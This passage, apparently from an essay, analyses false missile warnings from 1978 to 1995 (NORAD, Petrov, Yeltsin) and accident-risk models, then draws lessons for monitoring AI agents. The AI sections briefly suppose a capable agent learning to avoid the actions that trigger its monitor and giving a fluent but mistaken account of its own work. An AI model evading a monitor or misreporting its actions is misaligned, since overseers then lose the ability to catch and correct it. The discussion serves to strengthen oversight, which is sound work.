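The prior in these calculations is the base rate, meaning how common real threats are before any alarm sounds, and people easily forget it. Suppose a monitor reads a million agent actions, of which 20 are dangerous, and flags 99% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest. It will flag about 20 dangerous actions and 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 500 is real even though the monitor is right 99% of the time. A 1-in-500 chance that the threat is real is far too low to justify launching a missile, but it is twice the threshold for pausing the agent.

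The strength of the evidence is also harder to know than the formula suggests. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, an article by the computer scientist Alan Borning (1987), describes an alarm in October 1960 that indicated a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should respond. The 99.9% figure would have cleared a threshold of 0.99. A calculated probability covers only the false alarms that the designers had in mind, and a new system is likely to meet others.

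The harm from a false alarm also depends on how many came before it. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares American areas with different shares of false tornado warnings. Other things being equal, a rise of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, probably because people who have sheltered for nothing several times are slower to shelter again. The harm from a false alarm therefore includes some of the harm from later events, when people ignore warnings they have stopped believing. This matters a good deal when a person has to decide whether to let an agent continue. It matters less when the agent pauses automatically, because earlier false alarms don't make the software slower to pause.

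American missile warning already uses more than one threshold. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 instruction from Strategic Command. For troops within reach of short-range missiles, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones, a policy called "assured" warning. For an attack on North America, the warning has to be unambiguous. Many of the same satellites and ground stations serve both purposes. The thresholds differ because troops who take cover for no reason lose a few minutes, while a needless nuclear launch is a catastrophe. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but cannot bring it to zero.

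### Why haste makes both errors more likely

So far we have treated the evidence as fixed, but a shorter deadline weakens it. Suppose a monitor reduces everything it observes to a single score. The score varies randomly around one average when nothing is wrong and around a higher average when the threat is real. The separation is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the random variation. If the separation is 3 and the alarm threshold is halfway between the averages, each average is 1.5 standard deviations from the threshold. If the variation follows a bell curve, the alarm will go off in 6.7% of harmless cases and miss 6.7% of real threats.

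If the score averages independent readings that arrive at a steady rate, their random errors partly cancel, so the separation grows with the square root of time. Cutting the time to a quarter halves the separation to 1.5 standard deviations. Each mean score is then 0.75 standard deviations from the midpoint, and both error rates rise to 22.7%.

| | Full time, line halfway | Quarter of the time, line halfway | Quarter of the time, false alarms held down |
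|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| False alarm rate | 6.7% | 22.7% | 6.7% |
| Missed event rate | 6.7% | 22.7% | 50% |

In the last column, the operator keeps false alarms at 6.7%. The alarm line then has to sit exactly at the average score for a real threat, so the monitor misses half of all threats. Having less time also makes each alarm less informative. With the line halfway, an alarm is 14 times as likely to come from a real threat as from a harmless case when the monitor has full time, but only 3.4 times as likely when it has a quarter of the time. An operator who goes on treating alarms as before will be acting on much weaker evidence without noticing.

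The square-root rule is an assumption, and it fits missile warning badly because the evidence arrives in steps. An extra minute adds little while the missile is still outside the radar's view, but the minute in which the radar detects it, or detects nothing, may settle the question. A deadline just before radar contact is therefore far worse than the table suggests, while one just after it may do little harm. The rule also fails for a monitor that repeatedly rereads the same log, because each reading repeats the errors of the last and the extra time adds almost no information.

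### Alarms that outlast the window

Most false alarms turn out to have a dull explanation, and the danger comes from the ones that nobody has explained by the deadline. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use a simple formula for these. If alarms arrive at rate *r*, people take *m* minutes on average to resolve one, and the time available is *T* minutes, then:

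*unresolved alarms = r × exp(−T/m)*

Here exp(−T/m) is the share of alarms still open after *T* minutes. We get this by assuming that an open alarm has the same chance of being explained in every minute, so the number still open shrinks by a constant proportion. With *m* at 3 minutes, about 5% of alarms are still open after 9 minutes and about 37% after 3 minutes. Cutting the time from 9 minutes to 3 therefore leaves about seven times as many unresolved.

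The table applies the formula to 255 alarms a year, the number of times NORAD met in 1983 to evaluate a possible missile threat.

| Time available | Unresolved per year, if resolving takes 3 minutes on average | Unresolved per year, if it takes 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.3 | 9 |
| 9 minutes | 13 | 57 |
| 3 minutes | 94 | 155 |
| None | 255 | 255 |

Only the ratio of *T* to *m* matters, so resolving alarms twice as fast helps as much as having twice the time. A team that can't move the deadline may still be able to resolve alarms faster by improving its logs or staffing.

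The formula's weak point is its assumption that an alarm open for ten minutes is no harder to explain than a new one. Barrett and colleagues say this assumption rests more on mathematical reasoning than on data. The easy alarms probably close first. Suppose that 95% of alarms take 3 minutes to explain on average, and the other 5% take 30. After 20 minutes, 2.7% of all alarms are still open, about twenty times as many as if every alarm were easy. The formula is therefore likely to be too optimistic about long windows, where nearly all the alarms still open are hard ones.

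### Four estimates of the nuclear risk

In the 1980s researchers began using models like these to estimate how often a false alarm might lead to war. Their data came from NORAD's records of the three kinds of conference described earlier, which NORAD calls the missile display conference (duty officers), the threat assessment conference (senior commanders) and the missile attack conference (the president). According to NORAD's figures in Marsh, the number of display conferences about possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. NORAD held two threat assessment conferences a year from 1978 to 1980 and none in the other years. It had never called a missile attack conference.

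Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the sequence from alarm to launch. They found that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning. They also saw evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced into that policy in a serious crisis. Applying the policy to the NORAD data, they concluded that about half of all lengthy crises would include a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

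The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to the later study by Barrett and colleagues preserves their time estimates. Under launch on warning, their best guess was that American leaders would have about 20 minutes in an ICBM attack and Soviet leaders 16. In a submarine missile attack, the Americans would have about three minutes and the Soviets none. The later study also uses their work to estimate the average time to resolve an alarm at between 1 and 6 minutes, most likely 3.5.

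At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would contain about 21 display conferences. If one in thirty of them outlasted the time available, the chance of at least one unresolved alarm would be about 50%, which makes the result of one in two less surprising. The controversial step is treating an unresolved display conference as a reason to launch.

Marsh criticized that step in 1985, in response to a 1984 forerunner by Sennott and Crissey. She objected that they counted display conferences as false alarms, which NORAD did not, and assumed retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm stayed open too long. She also thought the rise in conferences was misleading, because new, more sensitive sensors needed calibrating, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. Her main objection was that the forerunner left out the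 people who evaluate the data at every stage.

These are good objections to using the figures for peacetime, the condition her own calculation assumes. They weaken the 1986 paper less, because its main result applies only to a crisis, when people may treat an open alarm very differently.

She treated the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms and rounded their frequency to one a year. A mistaken launch under attack would require false alarms on two different kinds of sensor to overlap for at least three minutes, long enough to carry out a launch order. In a 30-minute ICBM scenario, the second alarm must therefore begin within 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance is 27/525,600, or 0.000051, and the expected wait is 19,467 years. For a submarine missile with a 12-minute flight, the interval is 9 minutes and the expected wait is 58,400 years. She regarded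 even these estimates as pessimistic because the rate of one a year covers both kinds of sensor together, so her calculation also includes overlaps between two alarms on the same kind.

That result assumes that the two sensors fail independently. Borning accepted that simultaneous false alarms from independent systems were very unlikely in normal circumstances, but warned that in a system this complex nobody can be certain that all the assumptions about independence are right. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several safeguards meant to be independent, such as a broken computer that handles the data from both sensors. If only one false alarm in a hundred came from such a fault, a double false alarm would occur about once a century instead of once in 19,467 years. Requiring two types of sensor to agree is still an excellent way to filter out false alarms, but shared equipment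 limits how well it works.

Barrett and colleagues tried to model mistaken launches in both calm periods and crises. They built a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead to a mistaken launch, and ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. They used NORAD's yearly counts of false alarms and assumed about one crisis in 50 years, and at most three, each lasting 13 to 30 days. They had almost no data on the chance that leaders would launch on a false warning. They knew of one case in which a leader had explicitly considered it, in Russia in 1995, and no launch followed. Their range for this chance averages one third in calm periods. They had no cases from a crisis, so they allowed any value from 0 to 1.

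The median result was a 0.9% chance of accidental war between the United States and Russia each year, and the mean was 2%. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. Assuming that leaders would never launch on a false warning in calm times lowered the median to 0.3% and the mean to 1%.

The calm-time share may be too high. The model treats a threat assessment conference as an alarm that a second sensor has corroborated, but according to Marsh, the sensor site's display showed no sign of a launch in any of the six real ones. The model's makers also point out that cutting the rate of false alarms reduces the estimated risk by less than one would expect, because each threat assessment conference that went no further counts as evidence that the next one won't either. With fewer such conferences, the model has less of this evidence and gives each one a higher chance of leading to a missile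 attack conference.

More time to decide lowered the risk. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3%, compared with 0.5% if each took its forces off alert half the time. The formula for unresolved alarms partly assumes that benefit, so the result does not independently confirm it.

A fourth estimate, from Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013), starts from recorded incidents. Lundgren assigned units of risk to known and presumed mishaps of the Cold War and after. Alarms that left leaders fifteen minutes or less counted five times as much as ordinary mishaps during a crisis. Out of 100 units, he counted one mishap that someone had mistaken for an attack, and calculated that the Cold War had carried a 35% risk of nuclear war through mishap, or roughly 1% a year over 44 years. The one mistake is the Soviet satellite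 alarm of September 1983. The duty officer reported it as false, but Lundgren counts it as a mistake of the command structure because the officer's procedures called for a different report. Without that incident, the 35% falls to under 15%. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known, so the main problem may be how to classify them.

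The estimates conflict less than they appear to. A 50% chance in a crisis that comes once in 50 years is also about 1% a year, though this is the chance of a severe enough alarm, before anyone decides whether to launch. Marsh's figure is about 0.005% a year because she required two independent sensors to fail together in peacetime. None of these numbers is a reliable forecast. Barrett and colleagues note that 37 years without an accidental war rules out only annual risks above about 8%, at 95% confidence. Comparing the estimates is more useful, because it shows how much the risk depends on whether one false signal is enough.

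### Why a crisis lowers the standard of evidence

Barrett and colleagues assume that the two countries require evidence from two kinds of sensor in calm periods and from only one in a crisis. On this assumption, a display conference that stays unresolved during a crisis can count as a serious sign of attack. They acknowledge that outsiders disagree about what the real policies are.

According to Bruce Blair, NORAD's rules gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, meaning evidence about the enemy's intentions and preparations. Signs of attack from any two of the three justified a high-confidence report. In a crisis the intelligence would already be alarming, so a single false signal from a satellite or radar could be enough to justify such a report. NORAD also worried about sabotage and jamming, so in a crisis it was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor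 as a sign of attack. A broken sensor could therefore have the same effect as a false detection.

Bayes's rule justifies lowering the standard of evidence somewhat in a crisis. If the crisis raises the prior from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, evidence of 10,000 to 1 gives a probability above 0.999, and one sensor is enough to pass the 0.99 threshold. But the prior has to refer to the right period. If a crisis has a 10% chance of ending in an attack, and that chance is spread evenly over 13 days, the chance of an attack in any given half-hour is about 1 in 6,000 (which makes the earlier figure of 1 in 1,000 for an ordinary moment look very high). The same evidence then gives a probability of only about 0.6. The danger would be higher in some hours than others, and good intelligence might identify those hours. But a general sense that war is likely deserves much less weight than a radar track, because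 it cannot show whether a missile is in the air.

The evidence may also get worse in a crisis. Borning expected officers to be less ready to blame a warning on a computer error in a crisis, and thought that short deadlines would lead to poorer judgement and more mistakes in running the systems. He pointed out that nobody had tested the American and Soviet warning systems while both were on high alert. Under the 2011 instruction described by Hayes, an operator in peacetime has to take two separate actions to release a theatre missile report, a small safeguard that prevents accidental releases. In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow the operator to release it with one action.

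The combined effect in the model is large. With average inputs, the two countries spend about 0.16% of the time in crisis, or about 14 hours a year, but crises account for roughly half of the mean risk. An hour of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. This ratio is only as reliable as the inputs, and much of it comes from the assumption about evidence. Still, it suggests that a warning system's behaviour on ordinary days is a poor guide to its behaviour in a crisis.

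### Thresholds for AI monitors

The cost rule is the one that applies most directly to AI oversight. One monitor can trigger several responses, each with its own threshold. A 5% chance that an agent is leaking data is more than enough to justify pausing it. The same chance doesn't justify wiping the server if wiping it needlessly would do as much harm as the leak, because the threshold for wiping is then one half. An operator who uses one threshold for every response will either pause agents too rarely or wipe servers too often.

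The rule about lost sensors is much safer in AI oversight than in a nuclear crisis, where it could help start a war by mistake. If an agent's log suddenly goes blank, the operator should normally treat this as an alarm and pause the agent, because a needless pause does little harm and can be undone. For the same reason, the operator can lower the threshold for pausing during a security incident. Lowering the threshold for drastic steps is riskier, because staff who already expect an attack may count that expectation twice, first as a reason to demand less evidence and then as evidence itself.

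The two-sensor filter works for AI monitors only if the monitors are different. Two copies of one AI model that read the same log tend to make the same errors, so their agreement adds little evidence. A program that reads the agent's messages and another that records which files it touched are more like the satellite and the radar. Even these can fail together if both receive their data through the same software. Waiting for both to agree is worth the time mainly before an irreversible response.

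A company that operates AI agents has an advantage over NORAD in handling unresolved alarms because it can measure every week how many alarms there are, how long each takes to resolve, how much time is available and how many stay open unusually long. If staff take three minutes on average to resolve an alarm and have three minutes to do it, they will leave about 37% of alarms unresolved. Clearer logs that cut the average to one minute would reduce this to 5%, and so would holding the agent's action until nine minutes had passed.

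The comparison fails where the models treat alarms as independent random events. Unlike the moon, which could not adapt to the radar, a capable agent, or a person misusing one, might learn which actions trigger the monitor and avoid them. Alarms may also come in bursts, because one faulty update or one attack can affect many agents at once. The average resolution time from a quiet week would then greatly underestimate how long alarms take to resolve. An operator should test the monitor against people trying to evade it and measure how staff cope with many alarms at once.

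A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A million actions without a disaster show, at 95% confidence, only that the disaster rate is below about three in a million, and only if future actions resemble past ones. If a disaster would be as bad as a million needless pauses, a pause is justified when the risk of disaster exceeds about one in a million, and a record of a million actions is too short to show that the risk is below that. Planted test cases can show how often a monitor catches the kinds of trouble its designers have thought of, but not how it handles events they didn't foresee.

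## How false missile warnings were recognised, 1978 to 1995

Missile-warning crews have faced several false alarms that the systems' designers had not foreseen. Declassified papers record how the crews responded, in a few cases to the minute. Nobody launched a weapon in response. For AI oversight, how the crews recognised that the warnings were false matters more than the fact that they did, because an overseer could copy only some of what helped them.

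### Training data and falling space debris

On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited a Soviet early-warning radar in the Far East. To demonstrate the system, the unit's commander ran its combat computer in training mode without telling anyone higher up. The training data depicted a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. According to Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, the command centre of the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. In March 1979 the track of an American missile that the system's operators used for calibration caused a similar false alarm. Neither alarm triggered the procedure for retaliation.

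Some of the American alarms came from real objects. William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, listened in on the Pentagon's warning conferences. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes a call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Four or five minutes remained before the predicted impact. Strictly, the duty officer should have brought Brzezinski and the defense secretary, Harold Brown, into the call. The officer considered it but did not, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

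According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, the object was a rocket body falling out of orbit. The radar was tracking a real object but couldn't identify it, so its "high confidence" was justified only in a narrow sense. This also weakens Marsh's claim that the sensor sites' displays showed no sign of a launch in any of the six threat assessment conferences from 1978 to 1980.

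Another of the six involved real missiles. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the Soviet Union fired missiles from the Kuril Islands on the evening of 14 March 1980. This was not unusual, but the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes, when the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. Checking for computer faults would not have settled this case, because the warning was not caused by one.

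A false warning in June 1978 had been easier to doubt because it came from a radar that detects ICBMs only near the end of their flight. In a real attack, other sensors would already have reported the missiles. Odom (1978) observed in *Daily Report Item* that an attack was therefore very unlikely from the start. The conference on the warning lasted seven minutes.

### A simulated attack on live screens

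The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing because it came from a simulation of a full Soviet attack. The simulated missiles appeared on screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that officers had trained for just this kind of attack. Brown explained the episode to Carter in a top-secret memo, which Odom passed to Brzezinski (Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Brown admitted that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and he thought they had been right to begin the alert procedures.

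Officers recognised the false warning by comparing it with other sensor data. Some satellites and radars sent their reports directly to SAC and the Pentagon as well as to NORAD's computers. Within sixty seconds, officers at both places had noticed that these reports did not match the attack on their screens. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but working radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches. In less than six minutes, a threat assessment conference judged the warning false. Nobody called the missile attack conference, which would have brought in President Carter.

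By then some aircraft were in the air. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, lists ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, which took off without him. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also responded. Wright says missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews were going to their planes. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, a preliminary warning reached Minuteman missile launch centres. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. PBS and Brown may both be right, since an automatic warning could have reached the launch centres without anyone ordering a higher alert. Wright's account does contradict Brown's, and Brown is probably the better source on what commanders ordered, because he wrote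 within two weeks for a president who could check.

The missile counts are easier to reconcile. A National Security Archive headline gives 1,400, while Brown's figure of 200 covers only missiles from submarines. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data lasted three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to declare that no attack was under way. Brown's six minutes end with the conference's judgement, which may have come before NORAD's formal declaration. The Archive's headline also mentions eight minutes but says NORAD concluded that an attack *was* under way. That contradicts every other account, and I suspect someone left out a "no".

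According to the Archive's commentary, staff were testing software on NORAD's live computers when the simulated attack crossed into the operational display. Newspapers had instead reported that a NORAD employee loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money. The Soviet demonstration of January 1978 had gone wrong in much the same way, because training data had been allowed onto a system that could raise a real alarm.

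### Random twos

The next group of alarms came from a fault in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a failing component began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

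Brown described the results to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. On 3 June, the fault lasted half an hour. The senators put that day's first false display at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time.

| Minutes after the first false display | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, and within seconds 200 |
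| Under 2 | SAC orders crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly from radars that watch for ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 ICBMs that have supposedly all landed already; a threat assessment conference follows, and NORAD reports no attack |
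| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's controllers had phoned NORAD early on and learned that its staff could see no missiles. NORAD's screens received data by a separate route and stayed clear throughout. The separate route made the clear screens useful evidence, but it also meant that NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of any plausible attack, and different command posts were getting different numbers. The alert still lasted for most of the half-hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling one automatically started other preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne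 command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. A White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown records that the president's command plane had also taxied into position for take-off before an officer told its crew to wait.

The fault recurred three days later, on the afternoon of 6 June, while NORAD was running its system in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. Engineers had installed a program to detect a repeat, but it did not detect this one immediately. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, and SAC again sent crews to start their engines, although everyone involved knew about the earlier fault. This time NORAD reported at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. The president's plane stayed where it was, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

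Investigators traced the fault to a chip that cost 46 cents. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### Brzezinski's night call

The best-known story about these alarms has probably been linked to the wrong one. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles on the way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to 9 November 1979, the date given in the Archive's 2012 collection.

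Kimball (2019), in an essay for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980. Later releases support this date. According to the National Security Archive, Odom wrote of the Pentagon's conference call that night, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". The false displays that night began before half past two, and three phone calls fit more easily into half an hour than into six minutes. The figure of 2,200 also looks like the result of a fault that turned zeros into twos, though 250 does not. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) records that officials told the press in 1979 that they had not thought the November alarm urgent enough to notify top officials. This could have been a cover story, as the Archive suspected in 2012, but it may have been true if the call came in June.

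Gates, or Brzezinski when he told the story, most likely combined the cause of one alarm with the night of another. The call may well have happened as described, but it is poor evidence of how close the November alarm came to reaching the president.

### What changed after June 1980

Until June 1980 SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater defended the early alert as prudent, because aircraft have only a few minutes to escape and starting their engines does not commit anyone to a strike. But under that rule, a number on a screen counted as an indication even if no sensor had detected anything. The new instruction required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

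In orders of 12 and 27 June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff barred commanders from moving forces or raising their readiness on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive. The command posts also began keeping a voice line open between them. NORAD added a screen that showed what it was transmitting, and changed the routine messages so they no longer looked like an attack report with the numbers left at zero.

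The direct check was limited because only the satellites and the new submarine-missile radars reported to all four main command posts. The other radars, including those that watched for ICBMs, reported only to NORAD. In an ICBM attack, SAC would have had direct data only from the satellites. A satellite failure during a real attack could therefore have kept the bombers on the ground, so the new rule reduced positive control.

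Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers who had handled false data so well could have dealt with a real attack that began with a burst of it. They had noticed "an air of confusion" even after everyone agreed that the data were wrong.

A Soviet incident from the mid-1970s suggests that the worry was reasonable. A technical fault sent the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. In Podvig's account, about thirty centres received it and only one obeyed, because the others recognised it as an error. This was excellent negative control, but it leaves open how many centres would have obeyed a real order that looked odd.

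### Petrov and Yeltsin

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had been formally in service for less than a year reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, enough for its computer to declare a missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, had his crew check the equipment and software, but they found nothing wrong. Operators could also look at the picture from the satellites' sensors, and it did not confirm the launches. Petrov reported a false alarm. Investigators later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

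Petrov said that the picture was only one of his reasons. He also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense year, that an American attack would not have begun with a handful of missiles, and that the system was new and known to make mistakes.

Podvig thinks that others would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov, who is usually credited with preventing a nuclear war. The alarm seems to have gone up the whole chain automatically, so the General Staff did not need Petrov to report it, and its command centre received such alarms fairly regularly. Podvig finds no evidence that anybody there was preparing to treat this one as real. Even if they had been, Soviet procedure was to issue a preliminary command, which only made it possible to send a launch order, and then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

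The last point is the strongest. A lack of evidence is a weak argument here because, as Podvig says, hardly any documents on Soviet accidents exist and most of what people know comes from memoirs and interviews. There is better evidence for the procedure. Petrov's judgement still mattered, since his report helped the people above him reach the right conclusion, but there were several more chances to catch the error. That weakens Lundgren's estimate, which relied heavily on this incident.

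The seriousness of the 1995 incident has been revised down even further. At 06:24 UTC on 25 January, scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway. It was much larger than anything previously fired from the site and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, within view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula. The radar apparently raised an alarm, and news of the launch reached a command centre in Moscow. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had probably not reached the radar crew.

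The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the terminal through which Russian leaders would authorise a launch, to confer with his commanders. Podvig doubts this because no knowledgeable person without a stake in the story confirmed that anyone had activated the terminals, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Yeltsin did not issue even the preliminary command in any account. The incident is Barrett and colleagues' only known case of a leader considering a launch on a false warning, and it would no longer count if Podvig is right.

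### Would an AI overseer have the same help?

A second route for the data helped most in the American cases. An overseer of AI agents has one only if somebody builds it. An engineer who sees only the agent's own summary of its work is in the position SAC would have been in if its only data had come from NORAD. The engineer also needs a separate record of the agent's actions, and should be able to see exactly what the monitoring software sends to other people. NORAD could not see exactly what its own system sent to others until June 1980.

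In the two American episodes, the random twos looked wrong to anyone who knew what an attack should look like, but the simulated attack of November 1979 was realistic, and officers recognised it as false only when they compared it with the sensor data. A language model's mistaken account of its own work will usually be more like the simulation, because it will be fluent and coherent. Checking the account against an independent record is therefore a much stronger test than asking whether it makes sense.

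Context also helped the crews. Petrov knew roughly how an American attack would begin, so he could dismiss a warning of only a handful of missiles. Nobody knows as well how an AI agent goes wrong, and a real failure may well start with something as small as one odd file. But the overseer does know the agent's task. If the agent was asked to correct a spelling mistake and has opened the payroll database, the overseer can tell that this is outside the task without a theory of how AI fails.

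Familiarity with false alarms made nuclear warning safer, but it could make AI oversight more dangerous. Podvig counts Soviet operators' distrust of their equipment among the things that kept them safe. It helped because officers who disbelieved an alarm left the missiles in their silos. An engineer who disbelieves an alarm lets the agent carry on, so the same distrust leads to the more dangerous error. Brown's worry about ignored alarms is secondary in the nuclear case but may be the main one for AI oversight.

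Podvig thinks the most important protection was probably the Soviet decision not to rely on launching before enemy warheads had exploded. Some Americans wanted the same policy. In 1979 Odom had argued against launching Minuteman missiles on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough" (National Security Archive, 2019). In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written after the June alarms, he called for forces that could absorb an attack and respond later, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". A company with good backups can also absorb an attack and respond later, at far lower cost.

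Waiting may also not tell an AI overseer whether a warning was false. In October 1979 and March 1980, people could wait to see where the missile came down, and they had their answer within minutes. If an agent may have copied confidential data or put a subtle error into a program, the absence of visible damage never proves that nothing happened.

### Why survival is weak evidence

This record does not prove that the safeguards work. After the November alarm, Brzezinski told Carter in writing that Brown considered the system "vindicated", since people had contained and corrected the errors. Seven months later, after three more alarms, Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". The June alarms had ended as harmlessly as November's, but Brown was having to rely more often on somebody noticing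 the errors.

A run of good outcomes is compatible with quite a high risk. The cases above include eleven alarms between January 1978 and January 1995, none of which led to a nuclear launch. If each had carried a 5% chance of ending in a launch, the chance of getting through all eleven would still have been about 57% (0.95^11). At 20% each, it would have been about 9%. The outcomes alone can therefore rule out a system that fails most of the time, but not one whose risk of failure is lower but still unacceptably high.

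No one knows how many false alarms there were. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven since 1960 and that NORAD had expressed no confidence in any of them. But NORAD officials told the senators' inquiry that computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, and that they had kept no records of this before June 1980. A higher number of alarms without disaster would make the safeguards look more reliable, but it would also mean that they were needed more often.

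There is a selection effect too. If one of these alarms had led to a full nuclear war, there might be nobody left to compile the list. Anyone able to compile it would therefore be likely to find that no false alarm had caused such a war, even if the safeguards were bad and the world had been lucky. How much to discount the record for this is a disputed question in probability. Smaller disasters, which include most failures of AI agents, don't have this problem because people are left to count them.

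None of the eleven alarms came during an acute crisis like that of 1962. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticisms the Archive summarises, asked what would have happened if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Such a coincidence is plausible, since the launches of March 1980 came only four months after the simulated attack. Russia's posture may also have changed. Since 2020 its published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on reliable data of a missile launch, and in 2024 the government widened this to cover a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the old procedures survive despite the published doctrine, but if they don't, we can infer less about Russia today from the Soviet record.

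Institutions also have reasons not to examine their own weaknesses too closely. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them was disturbing. In July 1980 a White House aide proposed a study of accidental nuclear war. Odom (1980), in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, advised against it, partly because it could lead to debates that "we cannot win" about the command system's weaknesses. Odom had himself spent months criticising the system's reliance on quick warning.

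How each alarm ended is better evidence of the danger than the fact that it ended. When the 3 June 1980 alarm ended, nobody had called the conference that would have included the president, no sensor had reported a missile, and the bombers were still on the ground. Hart and Goldwater therefore had good grounds for denying that the country had been close to nuclear war. The October 1979 radar track is less reassuring, because a sensor did report a missile and the officer in charge had to depart from procedure to keep the alarm from escalating.

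A company that runs AI agents can keep this kind of record from the first day. For each incident, it would note which check caught the error, how many checks remained, and whether the same fault or busy period would have disabled those too. Ten errors caught by the first of four independent checks are fairly reassuring, while ten that an engineer happened to notice just before the last step are a warning, even if none of them led to a disaster.

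## What a hurried human reviewer can judge

The officers who recognised the false missile warnings had several minutes, a second set of sensor data and a harmless fallback. Someone who checks the output of an AI system may have none of these. An army or a company can require a person to approve every air strike or payment and still have nobody who is able to catch a mistake. Review is meaningful only if it could change the outcome, which depends on the reviewer's circumstances as well as their skill.

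### Five conditions for meaningful review

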